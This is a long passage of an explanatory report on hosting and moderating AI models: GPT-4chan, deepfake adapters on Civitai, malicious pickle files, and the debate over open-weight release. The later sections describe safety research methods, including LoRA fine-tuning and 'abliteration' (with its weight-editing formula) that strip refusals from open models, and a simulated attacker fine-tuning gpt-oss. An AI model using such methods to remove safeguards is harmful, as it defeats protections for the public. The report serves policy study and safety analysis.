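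Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, initially decided to keep GPT-4chan online. He disapproved of the bots but thought researchers could learn from the model, and noted that its model card carried warnings and the demo on its page was switched off. He also noted that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. That was weak evidence of research value. According to The Gradient, all the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so Kilcher's fine-tuning may just have made the answers more random.

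Other users replied that the downloadable weights were a greater danger than the demo, because a bot could run on them and post thousands of messages. Hugging Face rushed out its new gating feature, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon disabled access altogether. Staff explained they could find no licence or gate that would limit the model to research. One of them later conceded that the company should probably have asked Kilcher, who had been in touch before the release, to wait until stronger safeguards were ready.

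By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and a user had posted a link to an Internet Archive copy in the same thread. GPT-J and the 4chan dataset also remained public, so a programmer could repeat the training. Later, frzr-labs made *Yotsuba*, a remake based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It is hosted on the Hub, but only verified researchers and safety teams can access it, roughly as the doctor had proposed in 2022.

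### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than posts, because a moderator can read a post and see what might break the rules, whereas a model is a file of numbers with a description written by whoever uploaded it.

Models are hard to moderate partly because they can contain other people's content. Researchers have shown that GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data, so a site that hosts a model may also be hosting private or copyrighted text. A model can also combine facts that never appeared together, for example by assembling a private person's biography from scattered web pages. Moderators cannot see any of this by opening the file, and may learn of it only after many people have used the model.

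The other difficulty is that a model can have many uses. A model that writes hate speech could help researchers build a filter to detect it. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a platform could judge: the developer's intended use, misuse that has already happened, and misuse that seems likely. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the easiest to check because the name and model card usually state it, but uploaders can lie. Checking for actual misuse requires evidence from outside the platform. Judging likely misuse requires staff who can forecast how strangers will use a model, and a strict version of this test would rule out almost any capable general model.

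Hugging Face's rules mix all three. The August 2022 version set standards for comments and discussions but left models to public debate. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a single list for everything on the site, covering sexual content involving minors, harassment, malware and breaches of a model's licence, among other things. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists three considerations for staff: where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the current policy also requires anyone uploading material that could help produce child sexual abuse images or terrorist propaganda to take steps to reduce that risk first.

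### What a host can do

Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which gives the uploader a chance to answer. But a woman who finds a model of herself may not want to draw attention to it. Staff also act on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member called no-mad told an app's owners that a private report had led the company to flag the app over material in its gallery. The owners could still edit the app, and could have it reinstated once they removed the material or added safeguards.

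| Measure | Effect on the platform | Limit once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| Content rules | Give staff grounds to act against an upload | Other sites may have different rules or none |
| Lower visibility | Keeps a model out of trending lists and feeds | Anyone with a link can still download it |
| Warning label | Shows a pop-up before the page opens | Copies elsewhere may carry no label |
| Gate | Makes each user apply for access | Any approved user can pass the files on |
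| Disabled demo | Stops visitors trying the model on its page | People can run the files on their own machines |
| Disabled downloads or removal | Cuts off new users | Earlier downloads keep working |
| Malware scan | Can warn users before they open a dangerous file | Comes too late for anyone who has opened it |

Some of these measures are weak even on the Hub. Anyone may propose the label "not for all audiences", but Hugging Face tells users to wait for the model's authors to accept it, and visitors can dismiss the resulting pop-up with one click. A gate collects contact details that the platform does not verify, and Gorwa and Veale suspect it is more "friction theatre" than protection. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers, but people soon shared it over BitTorrent, which lets users exchange pieces of a file without a central host.

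Gates also inconvenience honest users, and complaints about access were common in the discussions that Liu and colleagues read.

### Models of real people on Civitai

Civitai, which opened in late 2022, became the main site for sharing ways to make pictures of particular people. The usual method is to train an adapter on photographs of one person and add it to a general image model such as Stable Diffusion. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this training takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

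The three researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, first collected data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which people had downloaded about 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Most were adapters, and 14.5% also carried the tag "sexy". The subjects included little-known people, such as an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

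They then labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand, using names and descriptions from both Civitai and Hugging Face. Flux is a newer family of image models, released in August 2024. About 2,080 of the models were for generating identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. Such models made up 18.5% of the Civitai sample and 3.8% of the Hugging Face sample. The comparison is rough because on Civitai the researchers counted only adapters. Hugging Face also hosted popular sexual models, which drew 9% of monthly downloads among the Stable Diffusion models in the sample and 13% among the Flux models. Few of these were openly for depicting a named person.

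Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they cannot say how many downloads led to sexual pictures. Their count of models is more reliable. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 221,304 Civitai adapters and classed about 15% of them, or roughly 33,000, as deepfake adapters. They also found that the share of the site's images rated adult rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Civitai assigned those ratings partly by software, which tends to rate pictures of women as more explicit than they are.

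Civitai's rules already prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context". But they applied only to what appeared on the site, so an uploader could advertise an adapter with an innocent portrait and leave users to make sexual pictures elsewhere. Gorwa and Veale add that Civitai sent images made with a model to a human reviewer only if the model was marked as representing a real person or a minor, and people planning abuse had little reason to mark it. Civitai also let users offer rewards, called bounties, for models of specific people.

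Civitai did better where it checked uploads more actively. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for making photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. The company reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, so better enforcement against deepfakes would have meant hiring people or having far fewer uploads to check.

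### Payment companies and the move to Hugging Face

In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also stopped people earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from payment processors. LA Weekly reports that Civitai's card processor still stopped serving it from 23 May because it was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit material. The same month, Civitai banned all AI models depicting real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* notes that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so the payment processors' effect is hard to isolate. But in July a similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models and also blamed payment processors,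 according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models, and users began copying them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that volunteers had uploaded many of the copies to Hugging Face. They used names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name found nothing. They ran a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and find a link to the copy. One of them had also written a program that transferred models in batches.

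404 Media traced the copies with a list from Wagner and Cetinic, who had recorded the SHA-256 hash of each deleted model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names. A host with such a list could automatically block exact copies, but changing even one number in a file changes its hash. Hugging Face did not respond when 404 Media asked whether it would act.

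It is disputed whether the copies broke the company's rules, and uploaders could not be sure what those rules were. Hawkins and colleagues had concluded that models of real people probably violated a clause against content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented". 404 Media later found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade them. The company may have changed the wording in between, or the two may disagree about whether a clause on content also applies to a model that can produce it.

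In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined how such models spread across eight sites between October 2022 and May 2026. They searched with 99 keywords, used GPT-5 to sort the results, and found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one major site restricts. The total counts versions and copies separately, and it includes models for legal pornography and copyright infringement, so it is not a count of abusive models. Civitai hosted 10,678 of the 23,947 and Hugging Face 621. Hugging Face's figure is less reliable than Civitai's because the keyword search would have missed models hidden under names like "Test model".

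The sites themselves had mirrored about 41% of the models on other sites. One of the eight, CivArchive, publishes no content rules. It received a large influx of models on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its policy. Wang and colleagues report that 11.99% of models remained available after being banned from their original site. They call this a share of all the models in one place and a share of CivArchive's in another, so the number is either about 2,900 or about 1,000. They also found 1,102 GitHub projects that use models from their collection. Several combine these models with uncensored language models for sexual role play, in at least one case with characters described as minors.

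### Hostile code in model files

Files on a model site that use the older pickle format can carry code that harms the person who downloads them. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction calls a named function with given arguments. Programmers use this to restore complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the victim's computer. The model may still work normally, so the victim may not notice that the file has also copied passwords or installed another program.

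Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and lists the functions that a pickle file would call, so users can spot suspicious ones. Attackers can evade this kind of scanner by finding dangerous functions it does not check for. It can also raise false alarms, because some legitimate models need unusual functions.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove the risk from the file format itself. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a text header, which lists each block of weights by name, number format, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each, the loading program goes to the listed position and reads 33,554,432 bytes. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading program.

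This protects people only from code inside the weights file, not from separate program files in the same repository. A model in a safe file can still give harmful answers. Older pickle files remain in circulation.

In early 2026 hackers used Hugging Face to spread malware that could take complete control of an Android phone. Safetensors could not prevent this, because an Android app is an ordinary program that people install. Hugging Face is useful even to criminals with no interest in AI, because it stores almost any kind of file for free at an address people trust.

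Hugging Face prohibits malicious code. Removal works better against malware than against deepfake models, because people who want a banned deepfake model will look for another copy, whereas malware victims don't know what they are downloading. Deleting the file breaks the attacker's link and forces the attacker to host it elsewhere, but phones that are already infected still need repair.

### Is a dominant host a useful point of control?

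Gorwa and Veale call Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many developers publish and find models there. Its decisions can therefore affect a large share of users, especially because the Transformers library looks for models on the Hub by default. On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had uploaded all the models in the "Celebrity" count, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active uploaders could reduce the supply.

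The Civitai ban shows that removal can make models harder to find without making them unavailable. The site deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found just over 5,000 of them, about one in ten, on Hugging Face. Others surely survived on private computers and other sites. But users could no longer browse them by name on Civitai and had to know about the volunteers' index.

Mirrors weaken this control, though many of them also depend on hosts. According to Wang and colleagues, CivArchive mostly provides descriptions and links to files stored on other platforms. Those platforms could still break the links by deleting the files, but they would have to share information, because a file banned on one site may appear on another under a new name. Peer-to-peer networks are harder to police because they have no central host. Gorwa and Veale mention Shoggoth, a model-sharing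 service built on such a network in 2023 to prevent moderation.

How much abuse a platform can prevent by removing a model depends on who would misuse it. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. A teenager acting on impulse may give up if the model is hard to find, so even imperfect removal could prevent some abuse. Removal does much less to stop a skilled and determined person, who needs only one surviving copy. GPT-4chan's critics feared both kinds of user, and the company's decision mainly affected the casual ones.

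A host with this much influence can also suppress legitimate work. In 2023 Hugging Face removed two repositories that apparently let people make audio of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which prohibits political and religious use. Satire of this kind is lawful in many countries. 404 Media reported that the company had left singing models of Joe Biden online, and that China had blocked the Hub some weeks before. GitHub received a similar request from China in 2021 and apparently declined to remove the material worldwide. If Hugging Face enforces any licence an uploader chooses, it can turn one programmer's conditions into limits on political speech.

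GitHub has made questionable removals too. In 2020 it took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after a public outcry and set aside $1 million to help developers fight such complaints. The next year it removed code that demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's email server software. Security researchers normally publish such code once a fix exists, and some suspected a conflict of interest because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting users, GitHub narrowed its rule to cases in which attackers use GitHub's servers to deliver malware.

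Public records make such decisions easier to challenge. GitHub publishes the full text of government takedown requests. Hugging Face also keeps a public list, which contained ten requests from governments and companies in November 2023. But the company had blacked out part of the request about one of the Xi models and published no request about the other, so outsiders could not tell whether a government, the software's owner or an ordinary user had complained.

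## Since 2023: does open release make AI safer or more dangerous?

A public dispute over whether developers should release powerful models at all began in March 2023, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and let only approved researchers download them. On 3 March a 4chan user posted a BitTorrent link to the models. Somebody else then proposed adding the link to the instructions on Meta's GitHub page, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Later that month Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a program that fetched the leaked files. GitHub removed the program, but the weights kept circulating.

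Outsiders put the LLaMA models to use within two weeks. Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest one on a MacBook by quantising its weights to 4 bits. A Stanford University team fine-tuned the same model on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by a closed OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make. In the team's own blind test, it won 90 comparisons to the OpenAI model's 89. Stanford soon took its public demo offline because of running costs and false answers, but it had published the training data and code, so others could repeat the work.

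People drew opposite lessons from Meta's release of LLaMA. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticising the company for releasing the model with so few protections against misuse. A few months later protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to oppose what they called irreversible proliferation. Many programmers were delighted by the release. A Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that volunteers were solving problems faster than Google could, and that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over them. Meta sided with the programmers and in July published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

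The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about the danger of open release, because LLaMA was far less capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI launched the same month, and spammers could already download other models.

### The case against release

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to publish. They accepted that open release had done a lot of good.

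Their most basic objection is that nobody can undo a release. If an open model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can only publish a better version and hope people switch. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible for models that are good at cyberattacks. But AISI also counts permanence as a benefit, because users get a model that its maker cannot change or retire. Whether the risk or the benefit matters more depends on how much harm the model could do.

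Seger and colleagues also point out that users can remove an open model's safeguards. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals. This changes how the model responds but doesn't erase most of what it has learned, so more fine-tuning can reverse it. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the model's safeguards with one graphics card and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests.

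*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove a model's refusals without further training. While a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r* that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. They then replaced each weight matrix *W* that feeds into the list with *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*, which stops the model from adding anything along that direction. The method, which hobbyists call abliteration, worked on all 13 open models they tried, with little effect on other abilities.

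Supporters of release point out that closed models fail too, since people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past their safeguards. But the owner of a closed model can block a jailbreak once it becomes known.

Misuse is also hard to monitor when people run a model on their own machines. OpenAI could cut off state-backed hackers only because it could see what they typed. Defenders of open release usually reply that many honest users want this privacy, and that careful criminals will avoid a monitored service anyway. A law firm or a clinic, for example, may have good reason to keep its questions from an American technology company. The reply is weaker for careless criminals, because monitoring does catch them.

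The remaining argument is that release speeds up rivals, who can start from the published weights instead of paying to train their own. If developers are racing each other, they may also spend less time on safety. Keeping weights private only partly prevents this. Alpaca's makers, for example, paid for answers from a closed model and used them as training examples, a technique called distillation. A lab that sells access to its model therefore gives competitors some help, though less than if it published the weights.

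Seger and colleagues recommended seeking the benefits of openness by other means for models they considered too risky to publish, such as giving vetted researchers deeper access. How well that works depends heavily on who vets the researchers.

### The case for release

On 31 October 2023, just before the British government hosted a summit on AI safety, Mozilla published a joint statement defending openness. More than 1,800 people eventually signed it, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that it was naive to think only tight private control could prevent large-scale harm.

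Government testing is a good example of such scrutiny. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, without sending any questions to Z.ai. Evaluators generally have to test a closed model through its owner's service, as CAISI did with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

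However, the comparison with open-source software is limited. Programmers can read code, find a fault and send in a correction, but nobody can find a fault by reading 70 billion weights. In comments to the White House, Hugging Face (2025) made its strongest claim about scrutiny only for models whose developers also publish the training data and methods, which few developers of leading open models do.

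Open weights also help safety researchers. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction without access to weights, and AISI says some of its own work requires it too. According to 凤凰网科技, Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report counted papers from the latest editions of three leading AI conferences and found that three times as many used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. Some of those papers would probably have been possible with the supervised access Seger and colleagues proposed. But it makes critics dependent on the company they are studying, and other researchers cannot repeat an experiment once the company retires the model.

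Hugging Face also argues that open models are more reliable, because an organisation that hosts its own copy knows the model will not change overnight. The organisation can also run its copy on machines with no internet connection, which matters for some secure facilities. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, even without a signal.

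It is less clear whether openness also makes society more resilient to attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports Delangue's argument that a system which stops one attack can then protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A software company can send a fix to all its users, but many organisations are slow to install it.

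LeCun's main concern is power. In a 2024 interview with *Time*, he predicted that people would get most of their information through AI assistants, and argued that a handful of companies on the American west coast should not control those assistants. On this view, people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers.

This argument is strongest when several good open models compete. It is less convincing if people depend on a few large companies for open models too, since a company can stop publishing them. In April 2026 Meta, long the best-known example of openness, offered its Muse Spark model only through its own service, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It later published a smaller model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, under a permissive licence. Meta's earlier releases stayed available, but users had no claim to Muse Spark.

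### Measuring the added harm

Critics and supporters of open release often failed to address each other's arguments, because critics asked how much harm an open model could do, while supporters asked how much it added to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues took the supporters' approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed six steps for estimating this added, or marginal, risk and argued that existing research was too limited to estimate it for most kinds of misuse.

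Attacks on web browsers are a useful test of the framework. Browser makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw, and attack people who don't have the update yet.

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how. Here, a criminal with a few thousand dollars but little expertise uses an open-weight model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The victim only has to click on a link.
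2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Skilled attackers have compared old and new code in this way for decades. But it takes rare knowledge, which limits how many people can do it in the short time before the update.
3. Establish what defences exist. Browsers update themselves, and they isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, so an attacker may need more than one flaw. Developers can also describe a correction vaguely to avoid drawing attention to it.
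4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, its staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026 to turn published corrections for Firefox into working one-click exploits. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Closed models are better at this kind of work, but their owners can watch for it and refuse.
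5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten the wait between publishing a correction and shipping it, or publish the code later. It could also use AI to find flaws before attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. This reasoning assumes that the criminal can run a large model, can't get the same help from a closed one, and would not simply buy an exploit from somebody else. The evidence also comes from only one browser.

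The result is a real but manageable increase in risk, mainly for people whose software updates slowly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to a related case, the automatic discovery of software flaws, and judged the marginal risk low, partly because attackers and defenders already had good tools. They were more worried about sexual images of real people. The evidence for step four has changed a great deal since then, so their conclusion about software is out of date, but their method still applies.

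The method can miss risk that builds up over many releases, because each new release becomes part of the comparison for the next. If every release added 5% to the risk, each developer could truthfully call its increase small, yet after ten releases the risk would have grown by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer can avoid this by also measuring each model against a fixed limit.

### Can safeguards survive release?

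OpenAI used both kinds of comparison before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company simulated a well-funded attacker. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as dangerous as possible with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. In cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system to find hidden text.

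The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards. The altered model did slightly better than other open models on some biology tests, but did not advance the state of the art among them by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

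This test was more demanding than asking an unaltered model dangerous questions, and few open developers have published anything like it. But OpenAI chose the limit, ran the tests and had an interest in the outcome. It also could not test methods that had not been invented yet, and people who have the weights can keep trying new ones for years.

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some models, they removed texts that could help someone make a biological weapon, and for comparison they trained others with those texts left in. A filter first flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. This added less than 1% to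 the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. They resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training. Fine-tuning can quickly restore suppressed knowledge, but a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from new data.

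The filtered models could still use dangerous facts that the researchers put in the prompt, and a model with a search tool might find such facts itself. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out more of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering seems less promising against cyberattacks, because exploiting a program takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing one. A developer who removed all of that material would end up with a poor programming model.

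### Tests of recent Chinese models

Most of the strongest open models now come from China, and government testers have concentrated on their cyber abilities. In July 2026, AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from suitable for a technically trained beginner to requiring over ten years of experience. It also ran longer tests on simulated networks. The best documented of these is a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

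On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. GLM-5.2 got as far through the simulated network as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI puts less weight on the network results because they come from only a few networks, which had no defenders trying to stop the attack. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

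Safeguards did little to stop the testers. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but complied when the testers asked again. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full network run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks, but refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI tested the model as published and notes that people who run it themselves can remove the refusals altogether. Its results are therefore a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the model.

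The exploit tasks came from ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerable version of the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, along with the fix for the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Across all 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, tested with Anthropic's outer layer of safeguards switched off, earned 57.2%.

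Two weeks later, the two agencies published results for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that leading American models averaged 76.2%. According to TechInformed, the leading American models got to step 28.5 of a simulated network attack on average, while Kimi K3 got to step 17 and GLM-5.2 to step 11. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it access.

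Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three new and better-protected networks. Neither model completed the hardest of the three.

### How far open models lag

Researchers usually describe the gap between open and closed models as a lag: the time an open model takes to match a score that a closed one has already reached. Estimates differ because researchers choose different tests and models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index and compares the best models of each kind. Hugging Face's November 2026 report uses another combined ranking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days for individual models. Digital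 Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a US government test of a single model.

Mozilla uses data from METR, an American group that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and finds that closed models double the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months. At any given time, the best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can.

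| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best models on a combined index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best models on a combined index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Hugging Face, via 凤凰网科技 | November 2026 | Leading open models on a combined ranking | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
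| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Digital Watch | April 2026 (tests) | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Best models on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla also estimates that open models double their task length every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. More recent results give little reason to expect that. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, revised its index in October so that 60% of it relies on tests with private questions or answers. The best closed model led the best open one by 12 points on the revised index, up from 3 on the previous version. Even the 12-point gap counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, though Moonshot had not yet published its weights.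 New models had come out between the two versions and the subjects tested had changed, so private questions can't account for the whole increase.

Other evidence suggests that well-known tests overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that they lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2. On a popular public programming test, the model scored 75.3%, against 87.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private test, in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed its model's programming ability between those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. A developer may train on questions that resemble the public ones,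 deliberately or by accident, which makes its model look better than it is.

The lag also varies by subject. On one software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks and the leading model solved 74%, according to 凤凰网科技. On a test of scientific research tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models scored below 10%. Four months is therefore a fair estimate for familiar tests, but six to ten months seems more realistic for unfamiliar or specialised work.

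Individuals wait longer for open models that match the best closed ones, because the best open models are too large for home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reached the performance of the best closed models within a year.

### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. When a closed lab develops a model that is much better at finding software flaws, it can give defenders access first, so they can fix flaws before anyone can download a comparable model. Defenders had about five months between the release of Claude Mythos 5 and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. A browser maker can fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital that relies on old equipment may not even finish its purchasing process. Neither benefits unless the lab or a supplier gives it access to the stronger model.

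The same lag weakens the case for keeping weights closed. If an open model will match a closed one within half a year, withholding the weights only delays the danger. Delay helps when people can use the time to repair something, as with software, but much less when there is no good defence to prepare. If a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, five months would not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. In that case, it makes more sense to filter the training data, which would keep the information out of the open model as well.

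The lag could change, because it depends on companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai continuing to publish their best models. A single lab that keeps its own weights private has little influence over whether they do. If all the leading developers kept their weights private, the lag could grow to years, but that would take an agreement or a law, and it would also reduce the benefits that Hugging Face and LeCun describe.

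### Which arguments apply to a host

Several of these arguments concern only the people who train models. By the time a model reaches the Hub, its developer has already chosen the training data and decided whether to test what a determined attacker could do with it. A host could run such tests itself, but not on every model it stores. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network with a model like GLM-5.2 cost $460, at $46 each, so testing all 3 million of the Hub's models that way would cost almost $1.4 billion. Most are far too weak to need it, so a host could reasonably test only the few new models that rival the best.

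A host has only a brief chance to act on the argument that release is irreversible. It could hold back a very capable new model until somebody had tested it, but once people have downloaded the files, removing them has the same limits as it did on Civitai. A large developer could also publish on its own website or on ModelScope instead. The worry about helping rivals likewise concerns the developer's decision to release the model more than the choice of website.

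Hosts have more responsibility for derivatives. The original developer may have trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, but a volunteer can upload an abliterated copy and advertise it as uncensored. The host can refuse to store that copy or leave it out of search results.

A host also makes some of the benefits of openness easier to obtain. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model without the developers' help because both were on Hugging Face, and a university group can do the same without government backing. LeCun's argument about power is more awkward for Hugging Face, because he recommends open models as a way to avoid depending on a single supplier, but most of their users get them from one website.

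## 2023 to 2025: how laws and safety commitments treated open developers

In 2023 governments began drafting rules for AI models, mostly with companies like OpenAI in mind. These companies train a model, sell access to it and can switch it off. Open developers and platforms started lobbying because they work differently. Volunteers may train an open model, people they don't know may alter it, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released.

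### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the developers of the most capable models. On 22 June Clément Delangue argued for openness before the House science committee, calling open-source AI "extremely aligned with the American values and interests", VentureBeat reported.

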